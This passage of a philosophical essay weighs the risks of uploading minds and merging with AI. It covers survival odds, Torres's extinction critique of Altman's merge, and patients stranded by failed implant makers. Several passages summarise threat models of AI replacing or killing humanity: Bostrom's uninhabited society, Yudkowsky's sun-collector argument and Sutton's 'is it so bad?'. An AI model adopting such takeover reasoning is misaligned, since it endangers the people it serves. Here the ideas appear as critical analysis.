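Agar's table treats being conscious and being you as a single condition. In fact, a customer survives only if the copy is faithful, the copy is conscious, and the conscious copy is the customer. Suppose that the chances are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.5, and that they are independent. The chance of surviving is then

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.28

These numbers are invented, and the three conditions may be connected. If a mind depends only on how a system is organised, an upload is more likely both to be conscious and to be the customer. That would raise the result, but not above 0.5, the assumed chance that the upload is the customer.

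If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

0.28 × U > R

where U is the value of life as an upload and R is the value of the life the person can expect after refusing. So life as an upload has to be worth about 3.6 times as much. The table measures value in years and assumes for now that every healthy year, biological or uploaded, is worth the same.

| Person | Value of refusing | Uploaded life needed to break even |
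|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with an ordinary lifespan | 45 years | 161 years |
| Healthy, with Agar's life extension | 1,000 years | 3,571 years |
| Dying | 1 month | 3.6 months |
| Expects an 80 per cent chance that AI will soon kill anyone who refuses | 9 years | 32 years |
| Expects AI to leave those who refuse powerless, which halves the value of each year | 22.5 years | 80 years |

An uploaded life of 1,000 years would be worth the risk even for a healthy person with an ordinary lifespan. Agar would answer that the thousandth year is worth much less than the first. A simpler reason to refuse is that the person can upload later. Uploading today gives an average of 280 years, while living out the remaining 45 years and then uploading gives 325. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 16 per cent chance that sudden death or dementia will prevent the upload. If engineers meanwhile raised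 the chance of a faithful copy from 0.7 to 0.9, waiting would be better even with a one-in-three chance of missing out.

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness, who can't wait. His confidence in life extension therefore matters a great deal, because if medicine has not delivered it by the time uploading arrives, many customers will be in this position. Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, imagines a salesman at a hospital bedside and concludes that the patient should probably sign, since there is nothing to lose. That is nearly right, but the patient could lose a last month with the family, or the money they would have inherited. A conscious but miserable upload could also be worse off than the dead.

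The odds of survival matter even to someone who is dying, because no reward can make up for having no chance of surviving. Schneider told Horgan that with a month to live she might make a "leap of faith" and try some brain chips, but she wouldn't expect an upload to save her.

Agar also makes an exception for people who would be in greater danger if they refused. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), which is about radical enhancement in general, Agar accepts that you should throw yourself out of a car that is speeding towards a cliff. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone who stays biological may feel like the passenger in that car.

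However, uploading to escape a threat from AI helps only if uploads would be safer than biological humans. The figure of 32 years assumes that AI would spare uploads. If AI were as likely to destroy uploads as biological humans, the threat would cancel out and the figure would go back to 161 years. People facing this choice should also try to slow AI down, and should prefer an implant that leaves the brain intact if that gives enough protection. The prospect of being powerless is a weaker reason to upload than the prospect of being killed, since many people have had good lives under governments they couldn't influence.

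The exact odds therefore matter less than what you would lose by refusing. Changing the chance that the copy is you from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles every figure in the last column, but the dying person still needs only about seven months. The calculation also gives no value to a successor who isn't you. In *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, Mandik (2015) suggests that someone might care about uploads as people care about their adopted children or a team they support. That could be a good reason to create an upload without being a reason to expect to survive as one.

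### Why the first uploads couldn't reassure the rest

Letting others go first helps cautious patients judge most new operations, but it may not show them whether uploads are conscious. Kurzweil expects uploads to be so intelligent and emotionally expressive that they will convince people they are conscious, and to get angry with anyone who doubts it. Agar replies that Searle would predict the same behaviour from uploads that were not conscious. Such an upload could sincerely claim to be conscious, just as the patient in the chip test sincerely reports feeling thirsty.

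If a conscious upload were a new person, its claim to have survived would also be unreliable. Turner and Schneider point out that it would probably believe it was the original, and it would have no way of knowing whether the person it remembered being had died.

The first customers could still tell us something. An upload that couldn't recognise its daughter would show that the copying had failed. Suppose that thousands of uploads pass every such test, so that the chance of a faithful copy rises from 0.7 to 1. The chance of survival is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose that a faithful copy always reports success, whether or not the customer survived. By Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of survival after hearing the report, the result is

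(1 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.4

The report changes nothing. A million more happy uploads would leave the chance at 0.4.

People who believe they would survive uploading might come to outnumber their critics, because they can copy themselves. Mandik, who finds the cases for and against uploading equally strong, compares Mary, who believes that she can survive through digital backups, with Bob, who doesn't. Mary's copies share her belief and make more copies, while Bob makes none. If ten people out of a hundred think like Mary and their numbers double every year, after ten years there are 10,240 of them and at most 90 people like Bob. More than 99 per cent of the population would then say that uploading works, even if it had killed everyone who tried it.

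In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), which Mandik uses as an example, uploaded people offer to save Earth's biological inhabitants from a deadly burst of radiation by uploading them. The inhabitants refuse because they don't think uploading is survival. Neither side persuades the other, and the inhabitants die.

### If everyone uploads

The risk looks different when everyone takes it. If eight billion people each had an operation with a 20 per cent death rate, about 1.6 billion would die and 6.4 billion would live. Uploading, however, fails for everybody if computers can't be conscious, so a 20 per cent chance that they can't is a 20 per cent chance of losing all eight billion. The average number of deaths is the same in both cases, but only uploading could leave nobody alive.

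*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how consciousness might disappear without anyone choosing to give it up. Some people upload their minds and make many copies of themselves. To save effort, the uploads start renting mental modules, first for arithmetic, then for finding the right words, and eventually for making decisions about their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and competitors gradually replace them. The result could be a society of enormous wealth and technical skill in which no one is conscious. Bostrom calls it "uninhabited", and in *Superintelligence* he compares it to a Disneyland with no children.

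Bostrom doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans. He thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, as long as somebody is there to benefit. His story also shows that even after a successful upload, conscious uploads could lose their consciousness by contracting out more and more of their thinking.

Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for gradual uploading to turn everyone into zombies, who behave as before but have no conscious experience. If that happened, it might be very hard to raise the alarm. If he is right that familiarity will make such doubts seem ridiculous, people will stop asking whether uploads are conscious, even if no one has answered the question.

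In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. One could make the same case for mass uploading, since we are all going to die. But when a patient dies in surgery, other people live on, whereas a failed mass upload could leave no one alive. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist, so his calculation leaves out the later generations who would then never be born.

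An obvious precaution is to keep some people unmerged. If a tenth of humanity stayed biological and uploading turned out to be death, there would still be hundreds of millions of conscious people. For this to work, they would have to survive alongside the uploads. Bostrom distinguishes two ways they could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might live on with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose they start with a tenth of the wealth, and their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year while the uploads' grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years they would be almost three times as rich, but their share would have fallen to about a quarter of one per cent.

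The unmerged minority could live well on that if the uploads left them alone, but Agar sees little chance of a stable agreement between people whose powers hardly change and beings whose powers grow exponentially. The minority would also have to resist pressure to merge for generations, and it couldn't warn the others of a mistake it had no way to detect. Keeping some people unmerged is worth doing, but it isn't an adequate hedge by itself. It would work much better if most people kept their biological brains and uploading remained rare, perhaps limited to the dying.

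### Schneider's advice

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". Philosophers have argued about the self for centuries, and the enhancements on offer closely resemble the imaginary cases they disagree about. Buyers should therefore be wary of anyone who promises them that they will survive. Engineers and business leaders have no special expertise on this question. Turner and Schneider want a regulator such as the FDA to require sellers to disclose the dispute about identity, as drug companies must disclose side effects. They also suggest something like the counselling that many American hospitals require before a genetic test.

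A counsellor could explain the dispute but could not tell a customer the odds. Being humble about the answer doesn't always mean refusing to merge. A healthy person who is unsure has good reason to wait, but a dying person who is equally unsure may have good reason to go ahead. Schneider would choose slow, biological enhancements for herself. But she told Horgan that after hundreds of years of being herself she might want a change, and might then enhance radically even knowing that it could end her existence.

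## Is merging a disguised replacement of humankind?

An upload could be conscious, and could even be the person who paid for it, without being a member of our species. Émile Torres therefore thinks that the "successful merge" Altman hoped for would itself be the end of humankind. Torres set out the case in The Nation in July 2026, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An uploaded mind would be so unlike a biological human that it would belong to a new species.
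2. The merge that Altman and others in Silicon Valley want ends in uploading.
3. So a completed merge would create a new species.
4. The new species would run the world, and biological humans would lose their power, then their usefulness, and finally their lives.
5. The end of our species is human extinction, even if it leaves successors.
6. So a completed merge would bring about human extinction.

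### Terminal and final extinction

The fifth step depends on the distinction between terminal extinction, which is the end of our species, and final extinction, which is its end without successors. Someone who says we must avoid human extinction may mean only the final kind, and may not mind if our species disappears once posthumans exist. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, calls this a linguistic trick, because most listeners will think the speaker wants to protect *Homo sapiens*.

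Another way to get the same result is to widen the word "human". Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses two examples. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones. Such definitions matter in the study of existential risk, which covers threats of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They lead to different verdicts on the same events:

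| What happens | Human means Homo sapiens | Greaves and MacAskill | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| An AI without moral status kills everyone | Extinction | Extinction | Humanity continues |
| An AI with our moral status kills everyone | Extinction | Humanity continues, if the AI is our descendant | Humanity continues |
| Everyone uploads, and nobody has biological children again | Extinction | Humanity continues, if uploads have our moral status | Humanity continues |
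| Some people upload, and others go on having children | Humanity continues | Humanity continues | Humanity continues |

Torres is right that Bostrom's definition gives a strange result when a machine has killed eight billion people. But "trick" is unfair to Greaves and MacAskill, who state how they will use the word. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, finds that philosophers do not clearly agree on what the term means.

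We also can't judge whether an outcome is bad from a definition. The disappearance of our species could still be bad even if uploads count as human, and a merge that we call "extinction" need not be a disaster. People associate extinction with corpses, but terminal extinction could happen without any.

### Does merging have to end in uploading?

Torres calls uploaded people "digital posthumans". They would have no bodies and would never age, and they could pass memories and personality traits to one another at the click of a button. Torres predicts that the boundaries between them would dissolve until they formed one giant hive mind.

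It doesn't follow that uploads would form a hive mind. People can already publish their diaries and bank statements, but hardly anyone does. A faithful upload of a retired teacher would have her memories, her old friends and her dislike of strangers who ask personal questions. But Torres's argument doesn't depend on a hive mind. Its first step holds for uploads because an upload has no cells and can't bear or father a child, so it isn't a member of Homo sapiens in any ordinary sense, however much it resembles the teacher.

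The second step is much weaker. Altman didn't mention uploading in his 2017 essay, and elsewhere he called it the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, which implies that there are other versions. Torres relies on Altman's later remark that winning means people "crazy uplevel", but the explanation that this would happen by "reengineering them into digital posthumans" is Torres's own. Altman may have had uploading in mind, since he had said he would love it, but a pill that doubled everyone's memory would fit the remark equally well.

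Torres also accepts that joining people to machines is often harmless, and gives examples in The Nation that include pacemakers, cochlear implants and the electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease. Torres distinguishes technologies that "enhance humanity as humanity" from those that would turn us into something completely different. Noland Arbaugh's implant is clearly an enhancement by this test. Children don't inherit implants, so even if every adult alive had one, the next generation would still begin life as ordinary human babies. Of the five forms of merger, only gradual replacement and uploading could end the species, and only if people stopped having biological children.

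Torres could reply that people may cross the line between enhancement and transformation without noticing. Someone who already has chips for memory, vision and arithmetic may see little reason to refuse the next one. This is a reasonable worry about gradual replacement, but it doesn't show that a person who wants the first chip also wants the last, or that a society that allows the first must allow the last.

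### Students, chatbots and the first signs of a merge

Torres thinks we can already see the merge in students who hand their thinking over to AI. At the end of 2025, Torres asked a class of 350 at Case Western Reserve University to raise their hands if they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment that term. Two-thirds raised their hands. Their teachers had told them not to use AI. Torres argues that such students have made AI part of their thinking, alongside brain structures such as the hippocampus. If it suddenly became unavailable, they might experience the loss as serious but reversible brain damage.

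The show of hands doesn't measure how many students had done this. If one student had boasted about it to 230 others, two-thirds of the class could have truthfully raised their hands. Torres also cites better evidence from surveys. In one, 72 per cent of American teenagers used AI for companionship, and in another, more than half of teenagers used it for schoolwork.

These figures show that many young people use AI and suggest that some depend on it. But a student who can't write an essay without a chatbot is no closer to being a new species than a driver who can't get home without satellite navigation. Both lack a useful skill that they could learn. Torres says the "brain damage" is reversible, and if it is, this kind of merging is reversible too.

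Companionship is an even weaker example. In Truthdig, Torres denied that close friendship with a chatbot was a true merge, but in The Nation, Torres treats it as a sign that the merge has begun. The view in Truthdig is more plausible, since two friends don't become one being. Replacing workers with AI doesn't merge them with it either, though it may be a step towards a world dominated by machines, as Torres claims.

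A better version of the argument is that these habits make people more willing to accept a digital future. Testing it would require a study of whether heavy chatbot users are more willing than other people to upload their minds, or less troubled by the end of our species. Torres cites no such study. The polls Noah Smith discusses give some reason to doubt the argument, because Americans have been turning against AI while its use has spread.

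### Would a new species end the old one?

Even if some people upload, the rest needn't die out. A volunteer who uploads at 80, after raising a family, takes nobody away from the next generation. Suppose instead that a fifth of every generation uploads before having children, while everyone else has just enough children to replace themselves. After n generations, a population of 8 billion would have shrunk to

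8 × 0.8ⁿ billion

Torres mentions estimates that our species needs between 150 and 40,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to survive. The population would take about 55 generations to fall to 40,000 and about 80 to fall to 150. At 30 years per generation, that is between 1,600 and 2,400 years. The remaining families could stop the decline at any time by having a quarter more children.

Torres expects a quicker replacement. In an article on medical ethics, Torres wrote that our species "would likely not survive" in a world ruled by posthumans, but gave no argument for this. The Nation essay does give one, arguing that humans would become obsolete in the economy, science and politics, and that "Obsolescence makes us disposable".

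History gives this some support, since powerful groups have often taken what they wanted from weaker ones. But people can be safe without being useful to the powerful. Retired people still receive pensions after they stop working, partly because they vote and partly because younger people love them. The first uploads would have parents, children and old friends among the people who stayed biological.

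The uploads would also lose very little by leaving us alone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a superintelligence that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sun's light, so leaving a gap for us would mean giving up less than a billionth of the energy. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that the小 loss doesn't make us safe, since Arnault won't send you $77 merely because he can afford it.

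Arnault might send the money to his mother, though, because he cares about her. Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, whereas uploads would start with human affections and would need to keep only a trace of them to spare us. They might lose even that trace after long editing and competition, like the engineer whose values changed in the earlier example, and care no more about us than Arnault does about a stranger. The danger is real, but it comes from the uploads' values and power, not from their being a new species.

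In the 2025 paper on superintelligence, Torres is "quite skeptical" of the view that such an AI would kill everyone. If we can reasonably doubt that a machine with no human past would do this, we can also doubt that uploaded people would. Torres could answer that the people most likely to upload first are billionaires, whose past behaviour gives us reason to worry.

### "Enslaved and then eliminated"

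Near the end of the Nation essay, Torres makes a stronger claim: "By Altman's own account, we will be enslaved and then eliminated." Torres calls this Altman's "best-case scenario".

In the Nation essay, Torres first reports Altman's 2016 remark about enslavement correctly, as a prediction about a world without a merge, but later applies it to people whom a merge has left behind, which Altman didn't say. His remark, which Truthdig quotes in full, was that "Any version without a merge will have conflict", in which we enslave the AI or it enslaves us. He was giving a reason to merge. In his 2017 essay, the merge is the best case, and humans fade into "an evolutionary tree branch" only if they fail to work out a successful one.

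This is better as an inference than as a quotation. If some people merge and others don't, there may still be two species competing for dominance, and Altman has never explained why they wouldn't fight. But even if his reasoning leads to that prediction, it doesn't show that he hopes for that future. Torres takes the "one team" that Altman hoped for to be digital. Another critical essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, takes it to be all humans and all machines, in which case people could join it and keep their bodies.

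### Larry Page and the "specieist"

Some people in the industry have reportedly gone further than Altman and accepted that AI might replace us. The best-known is Google co-founder Larry Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument between Page and Musk at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk's answer, which the SSC Podcast (2024) quotes from Business Insider, began "Well, yes, I am pro-human".

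The story has several versions. Readly's *The control key* (2023), an extract from Time magazine, describes a passionate debate at Musk's birthday party in 2013, two years earlier. Musk and Page may well have argued more than once, since Musk raised the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. In court in 2026, Musk said he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives", according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the party guests, don't report Page saying anything that extreme. Musk also had a reason to make Page sound reckless, because he told the jury that OpenAI existed to be the opposite of Google.

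Page's most quoted words may not be his own. Torres says Page "reportedly" called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. As Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* notes, that wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection of a conversation with Page in his book *Life 3.0*. Torres also puts the sentence about competing intelligences in quotation marks, but it is a paraphrase by Metz and colleagues. They quote only one word of Page's argument, "specieist". The accounts are similar enough that Page probably held a view like this.

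If he did, his version of merging supports Torres. Page expected humans to merge with machines and a competition to follow, so merging would protect only the winners.

The charge of speciesism combines the idea that digital beings could matter as much as we do with the idea that it would therefore be fine for them to replace us. The first may be true if they are conscious, but the second doesn't follow from it. You can believe that your neighbours' children matter as much as your own without agreeing that they may move into your house and force your children out.

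Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that digital minds could matter but reject replacing humanity with them. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about minds of every kind, including those that run on transistors, and think humanity should build a superintelligence someday. But they call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right" and hope that humans or their descendants will live alongside the new minds.

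Torres nevertheless counts Yudkowsky as a pro-extinctionist, because he once said he would sacrifice all of humanity if it were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that care about one another and have fun. Torres is right to quote this startling remark. But Yudkowsky was answering a forced choice, and his answer doesn't show that he favours extinction, just as being willing to sacrifice one hostage to save ten doesn't show that someone favours killing hostages.

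### Peter Thiel's hesitation

In 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel began to answer, stopped, and said, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said, "Yes." Torres quotes this exchange, which is easy to misrepresent by leaving out Thiel's final "Yes."

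Thiel added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. But he didn't want to become "just a computer program that simulates me". "I'd rather have my body," he said. Torres still calls his view pro-extinctionist, because an immortal and radically altered body might belong to a new species.

Thiel's pause is poor evidence either way, though it is natural to be suspicious of it, since most people would have answered Douthat at once. Thiel saw more than one question in what Douthat asked, but didn't say which ones he had in mind. He was right to see more than one by the standard of Torres, who has written that the statement "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains what it means. If everyone became immortal and unrecognisable, the human race would have endured on Greaves and MacAskill's definition but perhaps not on Torres's.

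### Do supporters of merging want our species to end?

Torres sometimes uses a milder term than pro-extinctionism, "extinction neutralism". In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres defines it as the view that it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. A neutralist has no objection if biological families go on for ever, whereas a pro-extinctionist thinks the world would be better without them.

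| Person | What they hope for | The end of our species |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | A merge, in a form he leaves open | Says humans might fade away if there is no merge, and hasn't said that he wants this |
| Musk | Implants that let humans keep up with AI | Fears it |
| Ball | Merging, so that people still understand the world | Wants humans to keep their hold on events |
| Thiel | Immortal and greatly altered bodies | Said that the human race should survive |
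| Page | Merging, then competition among intelligences | Reportedly untroubled |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A halt now, and new minds alongside humans later | Call it a tragedy |
| Daniel Faggella | A "worthy successor" that governs instead of us | Would gladly hand over control |
| Derek Shiller | Artificial creatures with better lives than ours | In favour, once such creatures are possible |

Musk is the hardest to place. The introduction to an interview with Torres, in *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, puts him among those who see the replacement of humans as progress. According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote in April 2025 that it "increasingly appears" that humanity is a bootloader for digital superintelligence. But he had earlier hoped that this would be false, and predicting an outcome doesn't mean favouring it. However, he is building superintelligence himself,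 which counts against him. Reuters reports that the judge in the OpenAI trial called it "ironic" that he had created a company "in the exact space" he was warning about.

Dean Ball wants people to merge with AI so that humans can keep "our collective grasp on the world", as he puts it in Hyperdimensional. That is the opposite of wanting humans to be replaced, but merging might still lead to the result Torres fears if it went far enough.

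Shiller, a philosopher, is openly pro-extinctionist. His argument, which Torres quotes, is roughly:

1. The resources that keep humans alive are limited.
2. One day the same resources could support artificial creatures with better lives.
3. We should use resources where they produce the best lives.
4. So we should then "engineer our extinction" and leave the resources to the artificial creatures.

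Someone who accepts Shiller's argument has no particular reason to upload anybody. A mind that engineers designed from nothing might be happier than an uploaded person and cheaper to run. People want to merge because they want those alive today to be included in the future, and that has no weight in Shiller's argument. Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium on worthy successors in San Francisco, and his view doesn't require merging either.

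This is the main reason to treat merging and replacement as different proposals. A person could support both, as Page apparently did. But most of the evidence suggests that supporters of merging want to be part of the future themselves, and that some of them haven't thought much about who else will be in it. Torres's term "neutralism" fits those people better than "pro-extinctionism" does. They also have little in common with the older pro-extinctionists whom Torres describes in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, such as the efilists. That group, of perhaps a few hundred people, wants all sentient life to end because of the suffering in it.

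### What if everyone agreed and survived?

If everyone chose to merge with AI and survived, it is hard to see what would be wrong with it on Torres's own ethical view. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. If a catastrophe killed more and more people until nobody was left, further-loss theorists such as Parfit would think the outcome suddenly became far worse with the last death, because everyone who would have lived later was lost too. Pro-extinctionists would think it improved at that point. Equivalence theorists such as Torres would think that reaching extinction added no further harm, because extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it causes.

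Torres is an equivalence theorist, "with some qualifications", and accepts that if people everywhere freely decided to have no children, the disappearance of our species would not be bad at all. The same reasoning seems to apply to merging:

1. The end of our species is bad only if it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will.
2. A merge that everyone freely chose and survived, without suffering, would do neither.
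3. So such a merge would not be bad, even if it ended our species.

Torres would say that the second step doesn't describe anything likely to happen. In *Digital Eugenics*, Torres uses much the same duplication argument as Schneider to conclude that an upload would be somebody else. In that case, customers who expected to wake up would be dead, which they hadn't agreed to. The Nation essay adds that the technology companies mean to bring about the merge "whether you and I want this or not".

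Both objections are serious, but neither depends on extinction. If uploading kills people, it is bad even when only ten people do it and the species is in no danger. If companies force people to merge, that is wrong whatever species they become. Torres could rely instead on "humanism", a further-loss view that the 2025 paper mentions with some sympathy. If that view counts the end of our species as a loss in itself, the charge of extinction would matter, but Torres would have to give up the simpler view that nothing is bad about Being Extinct.

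### Have species always changed?

Nobody mourns *Homo habilis*, the early human species Torres mentions, so it may seem odd to mind if our species turns into something else. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has used this reasoning to defend a much harsher outcome. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him imagining that AIs take over and kill us all, and asking, "is it so bad?" He pointed out that we had succeeded many predecessors ourselves, and thought it arrogant to suppose our form should last for ever.

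Sutton's comparison doesn't distinguish between two ways a species can end. Parents can have children slightly unlike themselves for thousands of generations, until their descendants count as a new species, and no parent has to lose a child for this to happen. A species can also end because something kills all its members. Many species have ended violently, but that doesn't make it any less bad when it happens to another. A voluntary merge would be closer to gradual change, so the comparison with evolution supports Altman's case more than Sutton's.

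Torres would answer that the technology companies plan to replace the human condition with a posthuman one, whereas evolution never had a plan. That is a fair point about responsibility, since we could blame a company for what happened to us but can't blame evolution for what happened to Homo habilis.

Torres also thinks that such comparisons become more attractive when people believe their minds are similar to language models. Altman once wrote "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", using the linguist Emily Bender's term for a program that strings words together by probability. If he is right, Torres says, replacing humanity with AI might seem no different from one generation replacing another. But the comparison fails even if Altman is right about our brains, because people who will die anyway still object strongly to being killed early and having their house given to a stranger, whatever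 the stranger's mind is like.

### Are values and memories what matter?

Another reply to Torres is that biology is only our current means of having the things we care about. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo opposes theorists who think humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of future people. If he is right, the species has no extra value for a merge to destroy, and a happy life as an upload could be worth as much as a happy life in a body.

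Many of the things people most want to save could also survive. Torres quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's list of what would disappear with us, which includes beautiful singing, graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. Conscious uploads could sing, have friends and tell jokes, though they might need robot bodies to dance. If they kept our memories, they could also go on appreciating Shakespeare, and much less would be lost than if no one were left to appreciate him.

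Torres would probably answer that this shows at most why uploads would be better than nothing, not why we should prefer them to the people who already sing and tell jokes. If biological humans are still here and want to stay, sharing their values doesn't entitle uploads to their planet. This answer works well against Shiller, but less well against someone who wants to upload and leave everyone else alone.

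### The TESCREAL label

Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for a group of ideas that they think lies behind the race to build superhuman AI. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, explains the letters:

- Transhumanism: we should use technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities.
- Extropianism: we should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds.
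- Singularitarianism: people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism: nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism: a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better.
- Effective altruism: a community that uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism: our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

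Brennan thinks the label is useful for pointing out assumptions that outsiders might miss. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it would lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that intelligences descended from us should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but agree that voters should choose their leaders.

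But Brennan objects that Torres often treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist (the "EA" in the acronym) may worry about AI and have no wish to become posthuman. Another may give money for malaria nets, and we can't tell from her membership in the movement whether she would mind the end of our species.

Torres would reply that the overlap is very large. The passage in Naked Capitalism says views within the movement are "almost without exception" either pro-extinctionist or neutral. That could be true of the prominent thinkers Torres quotes, though Yudkowsky and Soares look like exceptions. Torres offers no survey of the thousands of less prominent people in these communities.

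Brennan also turns the criticism back on Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", by asking what would then happen to premature babies and others who need technology to survive. In The Nation, Torres supports technologies that improve the human condition. This partly answers Brennan, but it again raises the question of which improvements go too far, which the acronym doesn't help to answer.

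Asking supporters of merging what should happen to people who refuse is a more direct way to find out whether they want to replace us. Supporters who want only to merge can let the others keep their bodies, their children and a share of the planet. Torres is right about any supporters who can't accept that.

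## Who would control a merged mind, and could anyone refuse?

Anyone who merges with AI will depend on the people who keep the machine part working. Patients with implants already do, and when a company ran out of money, some lost devices they had come to rely on. In deeper forms of merger, the same kind of failure could stop a person's mind.

### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, joined a trial in 2010 of an implant made by NeuroVista, a Seattle company. A surgeon laid a strip of sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain. Computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures, and a handheld unit lit up red about fifteen minutes before one began. That gave her time to go home and take medication, and with the device she stopped having seizures. "We became one," she told Christine Kenneally, who tells her story in the *New Yorker* article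 *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021).

Leggett's implant read signals from her brain but sent none into it, so any change in her must have come from what she now knew and could do. That made the device closer to Otto's notebook than to a chip that supplies thoughts.

NeuroVista had spent $70 million by the time it closed in 2013. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could, but it had to come out because the company would no longer be there to help if a lead broke or the site became infected. She wept when Kenneally asked her about it six years later.

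The philosopher Frederic Gilbert tracked down Leggett and five of the other fourteen patients. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports that four of the six had felt more confident or more in control, one had ignored the warnings, and one had become depressed. Hannah Galvin, a participant who hated her device, told Kenneally that she had thought of her seizures as brief interruptions. The device, which was working properly, then flashed its warning light for as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day.

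These are small numbers, and Leggett first spoke to Gilbert two years after losing the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a later study by Gilbert and his co-authors, examines one patient in more depth through interviews covering six years. It reports that she suffered lasting trauma after the device was removed, and suggests that removing it may have infringed her rights.

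Gilbert believes that a new person emerged when Leggett and her device began to work together. Taken literally, this means that the surgeons who removed the device ended that person's existence. But Leggett remembers the drive to the hospital and misses what she had, and under all the main accounts of personal identity she would be the same person throughout. She lost abilities and a confidence she had never had before the device, which is a serious harm even if nobody died.

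### What changed these patients?

Deep brain stimulation does send current into the brain, and some patients report larger changes. In 2006 a French team published a study of 29 patients with Parkinson's disease. According to Kenneally, two years after surgery 65 per cent had seen a marriage or relationship break down and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers, although they were no more anxious or depressed than before. One man felt like RoboCop, under remote control. The 65 per cent is at most 19 people, and the study had no comparison group without implants.

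The current may have caused some of this, but so might changes in medication or the progress of the disease. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and could not cope when it eased. In another of his studies, of 17 people with brain stimulators, those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery tended to feel most estranged from themselves afterwards, which suggests the device was not the only cause. Gilbert and colleagues warn against predicting a personality change solely because someone has an implant.

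According to The Day, Judy Illes, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, doesn't believe that such treatments "change who a person is". The same article suggests that control over a ruinous illness, rather than the chip, changed Leggett's life. *Narrative Devices*, by contrast, argues that Gilbert's team took too narrow a view when they counted only two of their six patients as having a changed sense of self, because information about your own brain can affect your identity in less dramatic ways.

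More interviews might narrow the disagreement, but researchers have seldom studied the question. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* reviewed roughly a hundred studies on removing such devices, and only seven made identity integral to the discussion. Whether the device had changed Leggett or had only freed her from seizures matters less to the question of who has control, because either way she needed it to go on living as she did.

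### Lifetime support

Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an eye implant that gave some blind people crude vision. More than 350 people had one. The company began phasing it out in 2019 when it was short of money, and users could no longer get repairs or upgrades, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when she heard three beeps and her implant shut down, according to a passage by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris in IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Second Sight’s Retinal Implants Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*.

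Another user, Ross Doerr, said in a recording broadcast by Science Friday that the company had promised him lifetime support, which turned out to mean "the life of the company making the promise".

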